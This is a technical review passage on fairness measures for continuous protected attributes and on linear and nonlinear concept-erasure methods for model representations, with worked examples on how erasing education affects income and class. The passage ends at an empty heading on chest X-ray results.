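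A single measure of overall dependence does not show who is worse off. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) makes this criticism and argues for choosing groups that reveal disparities. For a single attribute such as age, an auditor can simply plot the average prediction at each value. In the lender's case, the plot would show that middle-aged people do better than younger and older people.

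### Mean parity or full independence

Petrulionyte and colleagues defend mean parity as the right goal when the concern is about averages. In job recommendation, for instance, one may want people of all demographic profiles to see similar salaries on average. Full independence would also require the same spread of salaries and the same share of very high ones. They argue that requiring full independence could erase real differences in people's preferences, such as for remote work or a short commute, and make the recommendations less useful for everyone.

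Their simulation shows how much the stricter goal, full independence, can raise prediction error. The outcome depends on two features, one whose average varies with the protected attribute and one that always averages zero but whose spread varies with the attribute. According to their formula, the best weighted sum of the two features has a squared error of about 0.03. Perfect mean parity requires dropping the first feature, which raises the error to about 1. For full independence, a weighted sum has to drop the second feature too, which raises the error to about 6, no better than a constant guess.

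The researchers built this case to separate the two goals, so the trade-offs may be much more similar in real data. In a second experiment, they predicted violent crime in the same 1,994 communities. The protected attribute consisted of ten percentages describing each community's residents by race, age, place of birth and command of English. A version of GDP reduced to two dimensions could not reach the lowest levels of DPVar. The researchers' own two methods gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and mean parity, but so did HSIC with linear kernels over most of the range. The entire HSIC search took 0.6 seconds, compared with 9 and 47 seconds for the two new methods. Linear HSIC failed in the simulation because the researchers had designed the first feature to have no linear trend with the attribute. Whether the more elaborate measure is worth using therefore depends on how curved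 the relationship is.

Mean parity allows large differences in outcomes when decisions depend on a cut-off. Suppose credit scores average 650 at every age and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50 among 50-year-olds and 100 among 25-year-olds. GDP and DPVar are both zero, but a lender that rejects scores below 550 turns down about 2% of the 50-year-olds and 16% of the 25-year-olds. Petrulionyte and colleagues acknowledge that DPVar does not control such differences and warn against treating a low value as proof of fairness.

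Several measures compare whole distributions between groups. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* defines parity by the largest gap between groups in the share of people below any cut-off. For the two ages here, that gap is 16 percentage points, at a score of about 582. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) describes a measure that adds up the gaps over all cut-offs, which gives about 40 points on the credit score scale. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests independence by training a classifier. HGR and HSIC with Gaussian kernels, which are among the measures for continuous attributes, would also detect the difference in spread.

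### From predictions to representations

All the examples so far concern a single prediction, but a representation can be used for many. Equal averages across values of the attribute are not enough to keep all of those predictions from depending on it, because a nonlinear model can still detect differences in spread, as it can after LEACE.

Kong and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of a representation Z at each age with its distribution in the population. They start from integral probability metrics (IPMs). An IPM takes a set of test functions, computes each function's average under two distributions, and reports the largest difference. Averaging over the values of the attribute gives the expectation of integral probability metrics, or EIPM:

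EIPM = E_A [ sup over test functions v of |E[v(Z) | A] − E[v(Z)]| ]

If the set of test functions is rich enough, the EIPM is zero only when the representation is independent of the attribute. The GDP of a later prediction can't exceed the EIPM if the prediction is itself one of the test functions, or the EIPM plus 2κ if some test function is always within κ of it. An engineer can therefore limit how much later predictions differ between ages before knowing what the representation will be used for.

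To estimate the EIPM, Kong and colleagues take each person in the sample, weight everyone else by closeness in age, and compare this weighted group with the unweighted one. They use smooth test functions for which the largest difference has an exact formula, so they don't need to train an adversary.

They compared this estimator with binning on simulated samples of 100 people. In one set-up, where their formula gives a true value of about 0.06, estimates from two, three and four bins were too high by 0.012, 0.037 and 0.056 on average. The error grew with the number of bins, probably because smaller groups differ more by chance. Weighting by closeness was almost exactly right at the best of three widths, but too high by 0.054 at the narrowest. The new method therefore requires choosing a width instead of bins, which the researchers do using separate validation data.

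They then trained encoders, networks that produce representations, with a penalty on the EIPM. On census records, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with age as the protected attribute. A model that links age to income may wrongly treat older people as well off, which could exclude them from support for people on low incomes. Earlier methods that split age into two bins reduced GDP only up to a point, and the new method achieved better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

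On the crime data, with the share of Black residents as the attribute, the penalty reduced HGR from 0.569 to 0.104 and raised the average error from 0.096 to 0.149. Training against an opponent that predicted the attribute gave the same error but left HGR at 0.384. Kong and colleagues estimated HGR with the density method. In the 2019 study of the same communities, that method gave a much lower figure for the penalized model than the neural method did, so the remaining dependence may well be greater than 0.104.

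### What an independent representation guarantees

If a representation is independent of age, so is every prediction computed from it alone. But a prediction can ignore information about age that the representation still contains. In an artificial example from 2020, Grari and colleagues trained a classifier whose predictions had an HGR of 0.30 with the protected attribute, while its internal representation had an HGR of 0.52. Adding a penalty on the representation reduced these to 0.04 and 0.05, and accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

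The stricter requirement did not reduce accuracy in their test on insurance data. Penalizing the representation gave a squared error of 0.962 and an HGR of 0.070, compared with 0.971 and 0.072 when they penalized only the prediction. Kong and colleagues found a similar advantage on census and crime data. They attribute it to overfitting, since the methods that penalized only predictions did better on the training data but worse on new data. In both studies, though, the encoder served a single known task. A language model's representations have to serve many tasks, so requiring independence would probably reduce its accuracy more.

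Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the smooth test functions that make the EIPM easy to compute limit the guarantee to smooth later predictions. A model that applies a sharp cut-off may therefore exceed the guaranteed limit. Their method also handles only one continuous attribute at a time, and they warn that requiring similar distributions for every combination of several attributes could be too strict. Independence in the whole population also doesn't rule out conditional leakage, the problem that He and colleagues found in chest X-rays. To address this, Kong and colleagues offer a version of the EIPM that compares only people with the same positive outcome.

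The guarantee also assumes that later computations use only the protected representation. Suppose the representation of a user's first word contains a random bit, and the representation of the second word contains the same bit if the user is under 40 and the opposite bit otherwise. Each is independent of age, but together they reveal whether the user is under 40. A language model combines the representations of many words, so testing them one at a time is not enough.

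## Nonlinear erasure and its cost

A linear eraser such as LEACE only has to make the groups' averages equal. With two groups and a 768-dimensional BERT representation, that means matching 768 averages. A classifier that also uses variances and correlations can draw on another 295,296 possible differences, one for each coordinate and one for each pair of coordinates, and there are more complicated patterns beyond these. To defeat every classifier, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of representations the same at every age or level of education.

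One shortcut is to compute many nonlinear features of the representation and erase the attribute linearly from those. Akbari and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because a classifier can apply a further nonlinear function to the new features. In tests by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, an eraser of this kind lowered a neural network's accuracy at recognizing the dialect of tweets only from 87.7% to 80.1%, where guessing gives about 50%. Newer methods train the eraser to reduce a measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute. No formula gives the best solution, so the result depends on how well the training goes.

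### Spreading out similar people

KRaM, a method by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, takes a representation and an attribute value for each person. The value can be a category, a number or several numbers. A kernel turns two people's values into a similarity between 0 and 1. A neural network then converts each representation into a new one.

The training objective uses the rate-distortion function, which measures roughly how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε. For n vectors of d numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, it is

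R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) Z Zᵀ)

This is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. Each entry of Z Zᵀ compares two people's new representations. KRaM multiplies each entry by the similarity K of their attribute values, which gives a second quantity, R(Z | K), and trains the network to maximize

R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|

where b is the value of R for the original representations. The first term spreads out people with similar attribute values, so that graduates, for example, no longer form a cluster. The second keeps the overall volume roughly constant. Without it the whole cloud could expand while the groups stayed apart.

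The researchers tested KRaM on two continuous attributes: the share of Black residents in each of the 1,994 American communities in the crime data, and an artificial attribute spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table compares KRaM with INLP, which needed the attribute divided into bins, and with random numbers. "Neighbours kept" is the percentage of the half of the data nearest to a point that is still in its nearest half after erasure, averaged over all points. It would be 50% by chance.

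| Representation | Artificial attribute: probe's squared error | Share of Black residents: probe's squared error | GDP of crime predictions | Squared error of crime predictions | Neighbours kept (crime data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 100% |
| INLP with bins | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 90% |
| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 59% |
| Random numbers | 0.174 | 0.251 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 50% |

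On the crime data, KRaM and INLP both removed nearly all the dependence of the crime predictions on the racial share, and INLP did less damage. KRaM's advantage was that it made the racial share itself much harder for a probe to recover.

Always guessing 0.5 for the artificial attribute gives a squared error of 0.083. KRaM's error of 0.109 is higher because the probe fitted noise, as it did with random numbers, so it does not indicate more thorough erasure than 0.083 would.

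INLP almost certainly did not erase the attribute completely, even though its result of 0.084 looks like complete erasure. In this dataset, the attribute sets both the average and the variance of each of 100 coordinates, and removing the direction of the averages leaves the variance unchanged. Averaging the squares of the remaining coordinates would recover the attribute with an error of about 0.007, or about 0.013 if INLP had removed half the coordinates. The probe, a small neural network, seems to have failed to detect this signal.

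To test erasure on attributes that consist of several numbers, the researchers used about 90,000 online comments scored for six religious categories. When they erased all six scores from GPT-3.5 embeddings, the accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. KRaM raised the probe's error by up to 76% compared with the best alternative. An engineer could erase education, occupation and income the same way, as three scores with one kernel.

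### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* presents LEOPARD, which compares groups instead of pairs of people. LEOPARD is a projection, so it keeps a chosen number of directions and deletes the rest. Training picks the directions in which the groups' distributions differ least, according to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

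With a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD² between two groups is zero only if their distributions are identical. For more than two groups, LEOPARD adds up the MMD² of every pair. Running LEACE first works better than using LEOPARD alone, which has trouble removing strong linear signals.

One test used three groups of words: male-biased, female-biased and neutral. After erasure with LEOPARD, a nonlinear classifier identified a word's group 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. LEOPARD removed 175 of 300 directions to get this close to independence, while LEACE needs to remove only two to equalize the three groups' averages.

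On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than KRaM at both removing dialect and preserving sentiment. Dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy after LEOPARD, against 53.7% after KRaM, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2% against 73.9%. A projection can only delete directions, so it does a lot of damage when a model encodes an attribute along a curve.

LEOPARD cannot handle a continuous attribute, because it needs groups. Six age bins require 15 pairwise comparisons, and sixty single years of age require 1,770, with few people in each group. The sum over these comparisons also ignores order, so a difference between neighbouring age groups counts as much as an equal difference between the youngest and the oldest.

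### Following the loss as erasure proceeds

Akbari and colleagues wanted to see how a task suffers as an attribute gradually disappears. Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, an encoder produces a new representation Z that minimizes

HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y)

where HSIC is the kernel measure of dependence, A is the attribute, X the original representation, Xᵢ the representation at the start of the round, and Y the task label. The last term is optional. The encoder thus reduces dependence on the attribute while keeping dependence on everything else high. A second step selects functions of Z that follow the original content closely but have no covariance with the attribute's features, and their outputs go into the next round.

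After each round, the researchers trained new classifiers for the attribute and the task and plotted one accuracy against the other. Obliviator reduced accuracy on the attribute to chance, both for gender in short biographies and for dialect in tweets. The best earlier methods left it 8 to 12 percentage points above chance with BERT's ordinary representations, and 12 to 14 points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task.

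The shape of the curve depended on the language model. With representations from BERT, erasing gender made predictions of people's professions much less accurate. With a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and access to the profession labels, the loss of accuracy was mild. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects how a model has mixed information about gender and profession, and not necessarily a real link between the two. The inference seems right for this dataset, but gender and profession are only loosely related in these biographies, where the most common profession is professor.

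Erasure also reduced accuracy more when the sample was more lopsided. The researchers made one dataset of tweets in which 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. Data on class are lopsided in the same way, since few people with little schooling are doctors.

### Edits that stay near natural representations

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that representations of natural text lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An edit that moves a representation off this surface may damage content it wasn't meant to change.

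The method trains a nonlinear probe for the attribute and computes, for each representation, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It then finds the nearest natural representations and the directions in which they vary. The edit may use only these directions, and its length may not exceed a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. After eight rounds of edits, the method trains a new probe to find what the last one missed. The strongest version, MANCE++, first runs LEACE and removes the largest difference in the groups' spread.

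The researchers tested it on 13 language models, erasing gender, sycophancy and safety separately in each. They set a limit on the damage done to a second, "control" attribute, such as profession when they erased gender. With a limit of three percentage points, a new probe beat guessing by an average of 19.0 points after LEACE and 0.1 after MANCE++, which met the limit in 37 of the 39 cases. After edits of similar size that ignored the surface, a probe still beat guessing by about 10 points, and those edits met the limit in only 30 cases.

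These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. For each eraser, the researchers picked the best round using the same test data they report results on, and they measured leakage with the kind of network that MANCE trains against. Their comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because one table shows Obliviator meeting the three-point limit in all 39 cases and another shows it doing so in only 13.

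MANCE does have a practical advantage for language models. Its output has the same number of dimensions as its input, so an engineer can put the edited representation back into the running model. Obliviator's output may have a different number.

Correlated attributes were harder to separate. In a test on 40 attributes of photographs, MANCE++ could stay within the tightest damage limit for 39 when the controls were nearly unrelated to the target, but for only 19 when they were closely related, as lipstick is to being male.

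### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

Simai and colleagues use a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e compresses the representation x into a code, and a decoder d rebuilds x from the code and the attribute value a. Because the decoder gets the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it. Training minimizes

average of ‖x − d(e(x), a)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), a)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes dependence between the code and the attribute. The code is the erased representation.

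Reconstruction replaces the terms that Obliviator uses to keep HSIC high. Simai and colleagues show that HSIC does not reliably indicate how much information a code holds. Dividing every number in a code by a million loses no information, since multiplying by a million restores the original, but HSIC with a fixed kernel drops almost to zero.

Their theorem measures information in bits. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X, and H(X | A) is the number still needed once A is known. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z provides about X. The theorem assumes that the representation is a one-to-one function of the attribute A and of other content U, and that U and A are independent. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and the code Z is independent of A, then

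I(Z; X) = H(X | A) = H(U)

For any code Z that is computed from X and independent of A, I(Z; X) equals H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A). The last term is zero when X can be perfectly reconstructed from Z and A, so no other independent code can hold more information about X. An eraser that meets both conditions therefore removes no more information than it has to. Because the theorem assumes independence, it doesn't guarantee that training will produce an independent code.

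The table shows results for gender in short biographies encoded by BERT. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Eraser | Accuracy at reading gender | Accuracy at predicting profession | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 of 768 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
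| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two papers used different probes, and Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs while the other paper reports the average of five, but the differences are large. Most of the accuracy loss in earlier methods apparently came from weaknesses in those methods rather than from hiding gender itself. The autoencoder erased gender less completely from a Llama model's representations. It kept about 81% accuracy on professions, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy.

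The theorem assumes that the other content is independent of the attribute, but this assumption fails for class, education and income. Simai and colleagues simulated such dependence, using three independent, normally distributed quantities as the other content. They formed the attribute by mixing the first quantity with noise and dividing the result into four equally common levels. They varied the correlation α between the first quantity and this mixture from 0 to 1.

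A probe of the code never did better than guessing at any correlation. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly readable, but the first became gradually less readable as the correlation rose. Some of that loss is unavoidable. The four levels capture 86% of the variation in the mixture behind them, so an independent code can account for at most 1 − 0.86α² of the variation in the first quantity. That is 78% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at 1.

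Of the work in these papers, this simulation comes closest to erasing education from a representation that also contains income. But it is a much easier problem, with three hidden quantities and 16 coordinates instead of thousands. The penalty also treated the four levels as unordered categories.

### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the same ceiling, H(X | A), without assuming that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute. Suppose four representations are equally common, two used only by graduates and two only by non-graduates. Identifying one takes two bits, one of which reveals the group. An eraser can code the first representation in each group as 1 and the second as 2. The code carries no information about education but keeps the other bit.

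An eraser that keeps more than the ceiling has to leak:

I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; X) − H(X | A)

so every bit above the ceiling reveals at least one bit about the attribute.

The paper also gives conditions under which an eraser can reach the ceiling. It assumes that there are finitely many representations and attribute values, and that no two groups share a representation. A perfect erasure function then exists if the groups' probabilities are the same apart from their order, as in the example, where both groups split 50–50. The paper concludes that the ceiling cannot be reached if graduates split 50–50 and other people split 75–25.

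That is true only of erasers that always give the same representation the same code. A randomized eraser can use three codes with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. For graduates, it gives one representation the first code and the other the second or third with equal probability. For other people, it gives the rarer representation the third code, and the more common one the first code two-thirds of the time and the second code one-third of the time. Each code is then as common among graduates as among other people, and anyone who knows a person's group and code can work out the original representation, so the eraser reaches the ceiling.

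The ceiling is less useful in practice than it sounds, because mutual information measures how many representations can be told apart, not whether representations with the same code have related meanings. If all representations in a group are equally common, any one-to-one relabelling reaches the ceiling, even one that gives a graduate's question about medicine the same code as another person's question about holidays. A classifier trained on such codes would have to learn them one by one.

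The assumption that groups never share a representation is the bigger problem. If the whole representation is the earlier coordinate that is 1 for 60% of graduates and 40% of other people, the ceiling is 0.97 bits. But any code that the eraser outputs more often for a 1 than for a 0 will be more common among graduates, so an eraser without access to people's education must discard everything. When there are more possible representations than attribute values, some information can always survive, though it may be far below the ceiling. Real conversations are more like these overlapping cases than like groups with no overlap, because people of all levels of education ask similar questions.

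In simulations with separate groups, the paper's erasure functions reached the upper bound when the groups' probabilities matched. For gender in word embeddings and religion in GPT-4 embeddings, less of the attribute leaked than with earlier methods, but the guarantee no longer strictly applied because the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples.

### Which attributes researchers have tested

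| Method | Kind of attribute it accepts | Attributes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| KRaM | Categories, numbers or several numbers | Gender of words; dialect; share of Black residents; an artificial number; scores for religion and for gender and sexuality; make-up in photographs; background colour |
| LEOPARD | Categories | Gender of words, with three values; gender; dialect |
| Obliviator | Categories in the tests; HSIC also allows numbers | Gender; dialect |
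| Perfect erasure functions | Categories that share no representations | Gender of words; religion; artificial groups |
| MANCE | Two values, or one level against the rest | Gender; sycophancy; safety; 40 attributes of photographs |
| Conditional autoencoder | Categories | Gender; dialect; toxicity; an artificial attribute with four levels |

None of these experiments erased a writer's age, income or education from text. The closest label to age marks whether the person in a photograph looks young. The dialect labels are usually used as a proxy for race, although they describe how people write rather than their self-reported race.

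KRaM provides the best evidence for income and age, because it shows that a network can be trained against a continuous attribute without dividing it into bins. Kong and colleagues also used age in their tests on census records, but their input was a table of facts about people. For education, the most relevant results come from the tests on three-valued gender and the four-level simulation.

The autoencoder could probably be adapted to age by giving the decoder the age in years and replacing the categories in the HSIC penalty with a Gaussian kernel. However, its proof covers only attributes with discrete values, and age would be harder to hide than two genders because the codes would have to match across every age. It is unknown whether the 74% result would carry over.

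### What a failed probe proves

A failed probe shows only that this type of probe, with this much training data, did not find the attribute.

Simai and colleagues edited a language model's activations with an existing method that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic texts. A new probe then recognized toxic texts with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%. But the edit was invertible, and after they undid it, a probe reached 84.9%. The edited activations therefore still contained information that the first probe could not use.

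Different probes can also give different results. After the autoencoder was used to remove dialect from one set of tweets, a neural network identified dialect with 52.9% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. A much simpler method, which predicts dialect from the labels of the most similar tweets, reached 57.3%. An auditor who had tried only the network would have reported almost complete erasure.

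A permutation test does not require choosing a classifier. The auditor computes the HSIC between the representation and the attribute, then shuffles the labels many times to see how large the HSIC would be by chance. Simai and colleagues ran this test on 20 separate samples of tweets at each of three sample sizes. If the erased representation were independent of dialect, about one sample in 20 would fail the test at each size.

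| Tweets per sample | Samples in which the test found dependence, before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The erasure looks perfect when tested on 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000, some dependence on dialect clearly remains, although HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84. Even the larger test's result depends on the kernel's width.

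The size of the test set limits what probes can detect in the same way. With the 2,400 test examples that Avitan and colleagues used for each language model, chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of about 50% by one percentage point. A probe that is one point better than guessing is therefore hard to distinguish from one that has learned nothing.

A failed probe is still useful evidence about similar classifiers. If a company plans to train a small classifier on a few thousand erased representations, and several such classifiers cannot predict people's education from them, the company's classifier is unlikely to rely on education much. The evidence is weaker for a chatbot's own later layers, which differ in kind from these probes and learned from far more text.

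## What happens to correlated attributes when one is erased

Erasing education from a representation also changes the information it contains about income, occupation and class, because all four are correlated. An example with three columns of invented numbers is enough to show what each kind of erasure removes and leaves behind.

### A worked example with three indicators

Suppose a representation holds only a person's education (E), income (I) and occupational status (O), each rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Every pair correlates at 0.5, a typical value in surveys. Class (C) is the plain sum:

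C = E + I + O

The variance of class is 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and its covariance with each indicator is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. R² is the share of an attribute's variance that the best linear formula can explain.

The crudest way to remove education is to drop its column. The best linear prediction of education from the other two columns is (I + O)/3, with R² = 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/3.

Linear erasure also changes the columns that stay. LEACE subtracts from each column the part that education predicts, which leaves

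0, I − 0.5E, O − 0.5E

Both I − 0.5E and O − 0.5E have a covariance of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with education, so the R² for education is 0. But class equals 2E + (I − 0.5E) + (O − 0.5E), and the two bracketed terms remain. Their sum has a variance of 2, so they explain 2/6 = 1/3 of the variance in class. If the data are normally distributed, that is enough to tell which of two randomly chosen people has the higher class about 70% of the time.

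Erasing class instead means subtracting C/3 from every column. The education column becomes E − C/3, which has a variance of 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. This remainder is part of education, so education is still predictable with an R² of 1/3. Erasing all three indicators sets every column to zero, which also erases class.

The table shows the R² for each attribute after each operation.

| Operation | Education | Income | Occupation | Class |
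|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop the education column | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Erase education | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Erase class | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Drop the education column, then erase education from the other two | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Erase all three indicators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure 1/3 recurs only because the correlation is exactly 0.5. If every pair of indicators has correlation r, dropping the education column leaves education predictable with an R² of 2r²/(1 + r). Erasing education leaves class predictable with an R² of 2(1 − r)/3, and erasing class leaves education equally predictable. At a correlation of 0.4, the R² is 0.23 after dropping and 0.40 after erasing. At 0.6, it is 0.45 after dropping and 0.27 after erasing. As the correlation rises, dropping a column hides less of that attribute, and erasing an attribute removes more of the others.

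Erasing an attribute also does more damage to its correlates when the representation encodes it only indirectly. Without an education column, the only combination of income and occupation that doesn't covary with education is their difference, I − O. Class covaries equally with both, so the difference doesn't help predict it. A language model also lacks an exact education column, since it can only infer schooling from what people write. If all three columns contain independent noise with half the variance of the indicators, erasing education lowers the R² for class from 0.80 to 0.19.

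### When the data are not jointly normal

These R² values depend only on variances and covariances, so they are the highest any linear predictor can reach, whatever the distribution of the data. If the data are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the columns follows a bell curve, zero covariance also implies independence. The zeros in the table then hold for nonlinear predictors too.

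Real data on education can't be jointly normal, because education comes in levels. Suppose half of all people have a degree, coded as 1 for graduates and −1 for non-graduates, and that incomes vary more among graduates. After erasure, the income column averages 0 in both groups, but its variance is 1.25 among graduates and 0.25 among non-graduates. If the column's values are normally distributed within each group, guessing "graduate" whenever the value is more than 0.71 away from 0 is right about 68% of the time.

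Erasing all three indicators leaves nothing in this example, because the representation contains only those indicators. In a representation with thousands of dimensions, the same operation would remove only three directions, and nonlinear traces of education could remain in the others.

In general, if a representation encodes two attributes exactly and their correlation is ρ, linearly erasing one removes a share ρ² of the other's variance and leaves 1 − ρ². Erasing education completely therefore also removes part of income, and the part that remains still helps to sort people by class. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear erasure has the same trade-off.

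### Dropping a column from real data

*Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, explains why withholding a protected attribute from a model often fails to make its decisions fair, as many organizations have hoped it would. A single feature, such as whether someone has visited Pinterest, may be only slightly correlated with gender, but a browsing history contains many such features, and together they can predict gender fairly accurately. A model that would have used the gender column can instead infer gender from the other features and make essentially the same predictions.

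The chapter also imagines a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its predictions would probably be more accurate than guessing in the United States, because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry is correlated with income. Deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this, since information about ancestry is spread across the genome.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the remaining columns of common datasets predict a dropped column. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.93 for gender and 0.99 for marital status in a census dataset, 0.79 for whether an applicant for credit in Germany was over 25, and only 0.68 for ethnicity in American employment data.

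Ceccon and colleagues then relabelled every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group as unfavourable in the training data, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Although the models did not receive the protected attribute, the gap between men and women in how often the model recognized a truly favourable case rose from 0.08 to 0.55. The gap between older and younger credit applicants rose from 0.07 to 0.25, while the ethnic gap in the employment data rose only from 0.05 to 0.09. These datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies. But when they removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the census data, the false labels did less and less harm, which supports their view that models learned the discrimination through the proxies.

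### What the task label reveals by itself

Erasing education from the three columns leaves I − 0.5E in the income column. This value reveals nothing about education on its own, but anyone who also knows a person's income can subtract it from that income and double the result to get the person's education exactly. The R² values don't show this side effect.

This is an extreme case of conditional leakage, which He and colleagues distinguish from what the task label reveals without any representation. They call the second kind of inference imputation. In their main test, the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A pneumothorax is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. The difference between the two shares,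 β, is 0.771. The highest AUROC that anyone can achieve from the task label alone is

1/2 + |β|/2

which here comes to 0.886. To see why, pair a random image that shows a tube with a random image that does not. In 78% of such pairs, only the image with the tube shows a pneumothorax, so the diagnosis ranks the pair correctly. In about 1% the diagnosis ranks it wrongly, and the remaining 20% or so are ties, which count as half.

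The same formula applies to education. If 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates have professional jobs, β is 0.4, and predicting who has a degree from their job alone can reach an AUROC of 0.70.

He and colleagues call this value the imputation ceiling. A classifier that is also given the representation can exceed it only if the representation adds information about the attribute beyond the task label. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but an AUROC below it doesn't rule leakage out.

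### Why global and conditional erasure conflict

Ordinary, or global, linear erasure makes the average representations of graduates and non-graduates equal across the whole population. Task-conditional erasure makes them equal among people with the same task label. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when the task and the attribute are associated, a representation cannot meet both conditions and still contain a linear signal about the task.

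In the jobs example, suppose a linear score averages 1 for professionals and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a degree. Since 70% of graduates and 30% of other people are professionals, the score averages 0.7 for graduates and 0.3 for other people. Global linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so an eraser has to remove the difference between jobs or shift people's scores according to their education.

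| Average score | No degree, other job | No degree, professional | Degree, other job | Degree, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals only the job | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After global erasure that keeps the job signal | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Graduates and non-graduates now both average 0.5. But professionals without a degree score 0.4 higher on average than professionals with one, so anyone who knows a person's job can use the score as evidence of their education.

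The shift also makes the score worse at recognizing professionals. A professional with a degree used to score 1 point more than a non-professional without one, and now scores only 0.6 more. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and among people with the same education a random professional used to outscore a random non-professional 90% of the time. After erasure, professionals with a degree outscore non-professionals without one only 78% of the time. Professionals without a degree outscore non-professionals with one 96% of the time, but such pairs are rarer. If half the population has a degree, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.85.

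The proof uses an identity that holds for any representation. Write X′ for the erased representation, A for the attribute, Y for the task label and E[·] for an average:

Cov(X′, A) = average of Cov(X′, A | Y) + Cov(E[X′ | Y], E[A | Y])

Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and conditional guardedness makes the first term on the right zero, so the last term must also be zero. If the task has two values and the share of graduates differs between them, the representation must then have the same average for both values, so no linear task signal remains.

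A stronger eraser would not resolve the conflict. A representation that is fully independent of the attribute but still informative about an associated task must depend on the attribute among people with the same task label. He and colleagues point out that fairness researchers already knew this result for predictions. *Classification* uses "independence" for a score that is independent of a protected attribute, and "separation" for one that is independent of it among people with the same true outcome.

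Conditional leakage can also occur when the task and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose half the population has a degree and half has a professional job, with the two independent, and a code is 1 for people who have exactly one of them and 0 for everyone else. The code alone reveals nothing about education, but together with the job it reveals whether the person has a degree.

### Erasing within task groups

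He and colleagues conclude that engineers should change the target of the erasure when a representation serves one authorized task. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), applies ordinary LEACE to a label with one number for each of the task's two values. In the jobs example, half the population and 70% of professionals have degrees. A professional's first number is 0.3 with a degree and −0.7 without one, and the second number is 0. For people in other jobs, the first number is 0 and the second is calculated the same way from their own group's average.

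The eraser removes at most two directions. Engineers need job and education labels to fit it, but can then apply the same matrix to everyone without those labels. After erasure, graduates and non-graduates within each job group have equal average representations in the fitting data. Across the whole population, their averages still differ by exactly the amount expected from their jobs.

The idea carries over to the three-column example if the task is to predict income and the data are jointly normal. The eraser then removes E − 0.5I, the part of education that income doesn't predict. Income stays fully readable, and education can still be predicted with an R² of 1/4, the same as from income alone. But the R² for class is still 7/9, compared with 1/3 after ordinary erasure of education. Task-conditional erasure of education therefore hides class poorly when the task label is a component of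 class.

It also depends on choosing a defensible task label. *Classification* gives the example of an employer who discriminates by demanding more education than a job requires. An auditor who compares only people with equal education will miss this discrimination.

### Results on chest X-rays

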